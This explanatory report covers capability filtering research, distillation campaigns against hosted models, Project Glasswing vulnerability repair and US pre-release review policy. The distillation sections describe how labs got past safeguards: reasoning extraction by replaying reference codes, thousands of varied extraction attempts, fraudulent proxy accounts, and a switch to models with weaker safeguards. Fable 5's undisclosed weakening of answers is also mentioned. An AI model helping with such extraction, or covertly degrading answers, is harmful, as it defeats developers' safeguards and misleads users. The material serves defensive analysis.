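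Discarding a whole document because of one dangerous passage wastes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

The largest filtered model learned so little medicine that an ordinary model could have matched its knowledge with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, and the corresponding fraction was one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

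Filtering did not make the models harder to control. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. Some researchers had worried that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it, and this result is evidence against that.

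Rathi and Radford also tested how much fine-tuning would restore the medical ability. Restoring it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing "unlearning", a method that suppresses knowledge after training. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. If this trend continues, undoing the filter will take a shrinking share of the compute used to train the model.

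### Training that resists modification

Filtering does not stop a later user from teaching the model the material that was removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow this teaching. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. They then used some of the removed documents to train the model against medical knowledge.

In normal training, each step adjusts the weights so that the next token in a document becomes more probable. After every 50 normal steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step on medical text that made the correct next token less probable. In simplified form, this step is

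θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(θ) is its error in predicting medical text, and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest. The usual step size is η, and c makes the suppression step three to five times larger. Normal training subtracts the gradient term to reduce the error, while suppression adds it to increase the error.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

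| Weights in the model | Removing documents | Removing tokens | Unlearning after training | Removing documents and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Compared with removing documents alone, suppression tripled the fine-tuning needed for the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 for the largest. Suppression did little damage to general knowledge but more to knowledge of biology, because biology overlaps with medicine.

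In absolute terms the protection is weak. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 20 books, and 0.01 percent of the largest model's original training data. Every model in the experiment eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi have also not shown that the advantage keeps growing in larger models, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 2,700 times as many as their largest model.

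Even the models with filtering alone recovered far sooner in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where they withstood 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues measured it by whether the model can answer specific questions. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and style long before its facts, which may explain part of the difference.

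O'Brien and colleagues also tried to slow relearning by training models on false information about dangerous biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess the right answers.

### Withholding an ability from the published version

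A developer could keep a full model on its own servers for vetted users and publish a weaker one. Moonshot's two builds show that a company can produce such a pair, but that the difference between them may be small. The weaker model also needs protection against fine-tuning, or users may restore what the developer left out.

Training two versions of a large model is expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to get both from one training run. One method, gradient routing, is meant to confine what a model learns about a chosen subject to particular weights, which the developer can delete before publication. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this kind of approach "knowledge localization". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out the advantage of getting two models, one with the dangerous ability, for trusted users,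 and one without it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models. A host could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, then let the model consult a database of that knowledge when it works for a trusted user. Filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge supplied to them as text, a weakness of filtering that the host would use to provide tiered access. This arrangement would not work for published weights, because anyone could connect the model to a similar database.

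Z.ai briefly withheld the whole of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would test and strengthen its safeguards in the meantime. Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave Z.ai a last chance to find problems before it lost control of the weights, but it did not limit what users could do with them afterwards.

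### Why filtering may suit biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data. They cite studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, perhaps because being offensive takes no special knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is precise and specialised, and a model can lack it and still be good at writing, mathematics and most other science.

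Hacking has much more in common with ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand what a program does, predict how it will handle unusual input, and write code that takes advantage of the result. Programmers use the same skills to find and fix bugs. This may be why K3.1 Pro still solved 81 percent of the tasks after Moonshot removed the security data. Filtering out enough data to remove the remaining hacking ability might also make the model much less useful for coding.

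Hackers can also supply much of the missing information. In Moonshot's test, the model had the program's source code and a hint, much as the filtered biology models had the summaries of papers. The result depended heavily on the model's ability to reason about new code, which removing old security reports does not take away.

Retraining is probably easier for hacking too. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so an attacker can train a model by having it attack many vulnerable programs, without collecting expert documents. Many questions in biology require laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive and take practical skill. The shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues count on therefore offers less protection against hackers.

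Removing hacking ability also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at identifying which ones are dangerous enough to repair first.

The case for filtering in biology is stronger, but the evidence is still indirect. The language-model experiments used medicine or harmless biology questions, and none tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Some developers already filter the training data for specialised biological models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells from the DNA model's training data, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Later researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and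 improved some of its dual-use abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. Many viral genomes are in public databases, so an attacker would not need to create the data to repeat the fine-tuning.

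## Distillation: training open models on the outputs of restricted ones

Even if a developer keeps a strong model's weights private, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The competitor collects answers from this "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to give similar ones. If the competitor then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use those abilities.

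Laboratories often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Some also let outsiders distil them. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, notes that DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows anyone to train on the model's answers. Training a rival model on the answers of a hosted American model breaks the developer's terms of use. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

### How a distillation campaign works

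A laboratory that cannot buy access openly can go through a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

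The laboratory then sends huge numbers of requests focused on a skill it wants, such as coding or using software tools. It can train its model directly on the answers. It can also use the teacher model to write practice tasks or to grade the student model's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer. Anthropic therefore hides Claude's raw reasoning and returns a reference code that its service can use to retrieve the reasoning later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the codes back into the full text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and used the few that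 worked in a larger campaign.

Laboratories can also get realistic questions from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. In one case, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

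### The disclosures of 2026

OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to disguise its requests, according to a memo described in Taipei Times (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning.

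Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. In February it counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it named seven Chinese companies.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
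| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, and an exchange is not always a training example. During one ten-day period, for instance, Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already extracted.

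The accounts can be hard to spot individually. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send. Alibaba's activity was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million requests a day from some 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this evidence. The US government supported the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory also names the developer StepFun and states that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

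Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The printed dates cannot be right, though the agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

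### The developers' replies

林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations and that DeepSeek did not answer a request Bloomberg sent outside working hours. China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' charges groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Huang Zhenxin, who heads its business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

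华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, who joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June and returned from a suspension on 1 July, so Moonshot could have had access to it for about 18 days in total. That is too short to build a whole model, but long enough for a laboratory to collect answers for a late stage of training.

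Anthropic's September report gives little support to the government advisory's claim that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus models. The only distillation case in the report that involves Fable or a Mythos-class model is Z.ai's attempts on Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

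### Why dependence matters

If open-weight developers get some of their models' abilities by training on the outputs of hosted models, a host's decisions about access affect open-weight models too. Releasing a strong hosted model widely gives these developers better outputs to train on, and tighter access could make their models take longer to catch up. The argument against restricting only hosted models, however, treats open-weight models as an independent alternative.

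Competitors value the newest models to distill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By contrast, Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But the public can use Mythos's underlying model through Fable 5, so a distiller who got past the detection systems could learn most of the model's skills there, apart from the ones Fable 5's classifiers block.

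Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3 are the best evidence that those blocks make a difference. Anthropic reports that Z.ai turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai eventually gave up. Its employees switched to another American laboratory's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, expressly because they judged these models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. Fable's safeguards therefore changed which model Z.ai trained on, and possibly the quality of the training data, but another company's model remained available.

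Distillation also removes safeguards, because classifiers run outside the teacher model and a student does not acquire them by copying its answers. Anthropic found in its experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, since better general reasoning improves performance on nearly all tasks. If this is right, blocking only dangerous questions will not fully prevent students from acquiring these abilities.

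### How much progress comes from distillation

The agencies' advisory calls distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because the number of exchanges shows how much effort a company put into distillation, not how much its model improved. An April memo by Kratsios made the more modest claim that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

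Anthropic says its research found that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Measuring how much it helped Kimi or GLM would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only their developers could do.

There is good evidence that Moonshot did much of the work itself. K3 uses new methods for handling long texts and passing information between the model's layers, which Moonshot says make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. K3 took first place in a public ranking of models' ability to program websites, ahead of the hosted models. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that copying does not produce top results. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had a commercial reason to say the opposite, acknowledged that distillation could not explain K3's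 performance. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that other researchers saw no evidence for the accusation.

Distillation may still have contributed substantially to K3. A company can combine it with a new architecture, which makes it cheaper to train a large model on general text, while a teacher model's answers are most useful afterwards, when the new model learns to carry out tasks. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia processors covered by export controls. If so, some of K3's progress may have come from the computing power they provided.

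The dispute also affects the case for chip controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser took the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models as a sign that the controls had failed. Anthropic replies that the progress depended significantly on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its estimate of their dependence on American models deserves some caution.

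Secret relaying could also distort measurements of open-weight models. If a developer's service forwards some requests to Claude, tests that use the service may partly measure Claude. Evaluators can avoid this by running the published weights themselves, as Irregular did with K3. Irregular's results were similar to the government testers', so relaying probably does not explain K3's hacking scores.

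### Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results support the distillation claim. K3 did well on general benchmarks but was far worse than the leading American models at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but few exploits, and a model trained on them would have the same gap.

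This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The leading hosted models had made a large jump in hacking ability in April, so a model a few months behind would have scored badly however its developer trained it. Anthropic also did not block hacking answers on every model. When it launched Fable 5, it noted that Opus 4.6 had no cyber safeguards that blocked responses. A distiller could have collected exploits from Opus 4.6, although they would have been worse than Mythos's.

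Anthropic's experiments also fit poorly with The Decoder's explanation. If models gain hacking ability along with general reasoning, leaving exploits out of the collected answers should not create such a wide gap. Both accounts could still be partly true if reasoning helps with simpler attacks and the hardest exploits need specific practice.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better at exploiting flaws, which Moonshot attributed to further training that included security material. Unless Moonshot trained it on another model's answers, it overcame the weakness without the answers Anthropic was blocking. K3's low exploit scores are therefore weak evidence of distillation, and K3.1 Pro's improvement is some evidence that an open-weight developer can develop this ability without distillation. A better test would compare K3 with a model of similar general ability from a developer that nobody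 has accused of distillation.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation, and with Fable 5 it began passing suspicious requests to a weaker model. Distillation is rarely obvious from a single request. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might do. Such prompts become suspicious when thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for heavy use of cheap subscriptions. A startup processing a large archive or an academic running a benchmark could match these patterns, so better detection depends on linking accounts to one another.

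Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts instead of banning them individually. Bans alone had achieved little against Alibaba. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Stricter identity checks also burden legitimate users. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. It can also require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans those who do not. The checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they do not stop a laboratory from using a stolen account or buying transcripts from a reseller.

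Anthropic also shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. People who study how models reach their conclusions lose the same information. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that Claude had reasoned about, because attackers used such edits to extract the reasoning. This probably inconveniences some developers who shorten or rewrite long conversations for ordinary reasons.

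The agencies recommend that hosts subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, which would contaminate the distillers' training data without alerting them. But a customer wrongly identified as a distiller would also get worse answers and have no way to know. Fable 5 initially weakened its answers about building advanced AI without telling users, and Anthropic made the weakening visible in response to strong objections. Visibly switching to a weaker model is fairer to honest users, but it also lets distillers see when to try another account.

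Distillers can move from one company to another, so hosts have reason to share what they find. Anthropic sends technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In his April memo, Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold distillers accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a US export blacklist. Blacklisting a developer would restrict what American companies could supply to it, but not the use of models it had already published.

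Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios predicted foreign developers who rely on distillation would find it harder to sustain their models' abilities as detection improved. If he is right, their models should fall further behind the restricted ones. AISI's December comparison found the lag roughly unchanged, but Anthropic introduced some of its strongest protections only in September, and Moonshot could have collected data for K3.1 Pro before then.

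## Project Glasswing: repairing software before others can attack it

Anthropic founded Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Each flaw they repair before open-weight models catch up is one fewer for those models to exploit. Anthropic has since published enough figures to estimate how much repair the head start has made possible.

### Who got access

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the chip designer NVIDIA, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also donated $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software, whose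 code anyone may read and reuse. Much commercial software depends on open-source programs that volunteers maintain.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says some of the new members came from industries with little representation in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

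This criterion favours suppliers whose software many others use. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small hospital benefits, but it still cannot use Mythos to search its own systems. Many European banks also lacked access. Several large American banks began testing Mythos within days of the announcement, at the urging of US officials. Bloomberg News reported in May that the French developer Mistral was building a model for banks without access to Mythos. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank.

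### What the partners found in their own software

After about a month, the first 50 or so partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. This figure comes from Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all grades, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

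Anthropic did not list the 10,000 flaws or count how many the partners had repaired. It explained that publishing details before users had installed the repairs would help attackers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company was asking people to trust it, and that almost none of the flaws had patches (updates that repair a flaw).

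Mozilla's results are easier to check. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security also uses this example to make the case for defence, since attackers can never again use a flaw that Mozilla has removed. Users still have to install the new version to be protected.

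### From candidate to patch in open-source software

Anthropic also used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and it publishes running totals. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a candidate finding and rates its severity. Anthropic then checks whether a fix already exists and sends a report to the project's maintainers, who have to design, test and release a patch. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check.

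| Cumulative count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November, based on the May totals for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November totals in Anthropic (2026).

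News coverage in September often repeated a bleaker estimate, that Anthropic had disclosed about 10 percent of its findings and maintainers had fixed under 1 percent. The estimate comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists coded fingerprints of findings so that outsiders can later confirm what Anthropic knew and when. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 (0.8 percent) were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixed (1.6 percent) at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

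Both percentages are shares of all candidates, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had checked and no maintainer had been told about. They also exclude the partners' own products, including Firefox. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of how slowly open-source findings are fixed, but not of Glasswing as a whole.

Checking is the first cause of delay. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings the firms had checked. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says many were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. The next delay is at the software projects, where maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write patches.

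Waiting is risky even if nobody leaks the findings, because an attacker could discover the same flaws independently. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were already finding them on their own.

### How serious the flaws are, and who else could find them

Claude often overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The software security company Echo compared ratings for 27 flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Claude rated eight of them critical, and outside reviewers agreed with only one of those ratings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

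For example, Claude described a critical flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates work across many servers. The flaw let an attacker control other users' tasks, but the maintainers scored its severity 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password. Source code does not show how people set up a program or whom they trust with passwords, so a model that reads only the code can easily misjudge the danger.

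These errors waste maintainers' time if they work through reports in Claude's order, but the flaws can still be real. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they had checked by November. The figure for May was similar, though Echo cautioned that Anthropic had probably not picked those candidates at random. The share confirmed can be much lower for individual projects. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one of five findings was a real vulnerability.

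Other critics doubt that Mythos gave its users much of a lead in finding flaws. The security company AISLE tested eight open-weight models on one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised at the launch, and all eight identified it. One used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. If small models can find the flaws, attackers did not have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, and defenders outside Glasswing could have started work without Mythos. But spotting a flaw in a passage somebody has already singled out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. A model that also flags many harmless passages would add to the reports waiting for a human check.

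Mythos had a clearer lead in exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections, and almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws. An exploit also helps a defender, because it proves a flaw is real and deserves attention.

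### Installing the patch

A released patch protects only the people who install it. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to install patches. They usually test an update first, because a faulty one can shut down a hospital's or factory's systems just as an attack can.

The number of updates has grown greatly. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). These totals do not show how many of the flaws Mythos found, but a company's technical staff have to deal with all of them.

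GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed that attackers can work backwards from a published fix, and they may need little time. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains web software for the OCaml programming language, publicly proposed a fix for a flaw and saw attempts to exploit it on a live server within minutes. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) adds that AI agents could find the exploit from a rough description of the problem. Publishing a patch can therefore make a flaw more dangerous for anyone slow to update.

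### How much repair a head start buys

A simple calculation shows how the lag and the speed of repair interact. Suppose defenders start with no known flaws, then discover D flaws and repair R flaws every month. An open-weight model catches up after L months. By then defenders know of D × L flaws and have repaired R × L of them, so the share still open is

(D × L − R × L) / (D × L) = 1 − R / D

Anthropic's open-source totals provide realistic rates. Between 22 May and 2 November, they grew by about 2,800 candidates, 650 reports and 100 patches a month. The table assumes 2,800 discoveries a month and a lag of five months, about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Mythos 5. Defenders would then know of 14,000 flaws when the open-weight model arrives.

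| Repairs per month | Repaired after five months | Still open | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the actual rate) | 500 | 13,500 | 96% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 12,500 | 89% |
| 700 | 3,500 | 10,500 | 75% |
| 1,400 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 1,500 | 11% |

The formula gives the same share of discovered flaws left unrepaired whatever the lag. Doubling the lag to ten months would double both the number of flaws defenders discover and the number they repair. As long as discovery outpaces repair, a longer lag means more repairs but also more unrepaired flaws.

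A longer lag reduces the share of flaws still open if discovery slows, which may happen once defenders have searched most of the old code. If defenders found all 14,000 flaws at the start and repaired 1,400 a month, half would still be open after five months and none after ten. At 100 repairs a month, fixing them all would take almost 12 years.

Faster patching alone would not clear the backlog. Anthropic reports only about 650 flaws a month to maintainers, so 77 percent of the flaws it discovered would still have been open even if maintainers had patched each one the day they heard of it. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If every flaw took two weeks from discovery to patch, only about a tenth would be open after five months. The real backlog is much larger than this estimate because findings wait to be checked and reported, and because the two-week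 average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet.

The calculation exaggerates the danger. It assumes that every candidate flaw is real and that an open-weight model could find them all. It also counts trivial and critical flaws equally, although maintainers can repair the worst first. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14 percent, compared with 6 percent of all reported flaws. Attackers also ignore most flaws. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Only one of the 126 Glasswing flaws in the public catalogue was known to have been exploited. The proportion exploited could rise as models make exploits easier to write.

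Other assumptions make the result too optimistic. The calculation counts a flaw as repaired when a patch comes out, although many users will not have installed it. It also leaves out flaws that defenders have not discovered, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

The results are far better where an organisation can repair its own code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic attributes much of their speed to not having to persuade outside volunteers to accept their reports.

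Giving more people access to Mythos in April would probably have done little for open-source projects, which already had more reports of flaws than they could handle. The restriction did more harm to excluded companies with their own programmers, who could have used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic justified the restriction in May by saying that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to give everyone such a model without also helping attackers.

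### Later efforts to speed up repair

In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security's scans. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model themselves, so they get much of its defensive value without direct access. A person must approve each patch. Anthropic also started a fund that offers $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate that work, or redesign programs to prevent whole classes of flaw. The credits pay for the use of Claude rather than for maintainers' time, so they help most where a model can do some of the checking and repair.

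Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to reduce the delay in reporting. Open-source projects that sign up get free, regular scans, and the service sends them the model's reports without waiting for a human to check them. Anthropic's reason, according to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), is that it had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

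Skipping the human check is reasonable only if most reports are correct. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version, across 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report and 11 real but already known, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov especially valued reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately.

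The scanner shifts the work of checking reports to the maintainers. Unchecked reports have no 90-day publication deadline, and projects can pause them at any time. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects with the longest backlogs are therefore the least able to use it, and they still need more people, or better automated tools, to write and test patches.

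## The US pre-release review that leaves out open-weight models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of powerful AI models before their release. In August, officials told companies that the review would not cover open-weight models. This is the clearest official US example of unequal rules for hosted and open-weight models.

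### The executive order

The order was less demanding of developers than some people in the administration wanted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people pushed for mandatory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme with a shorter testing period. The final text rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model.

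In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so officials could examine a model like Mythos 5 before the vetted organisations received it. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

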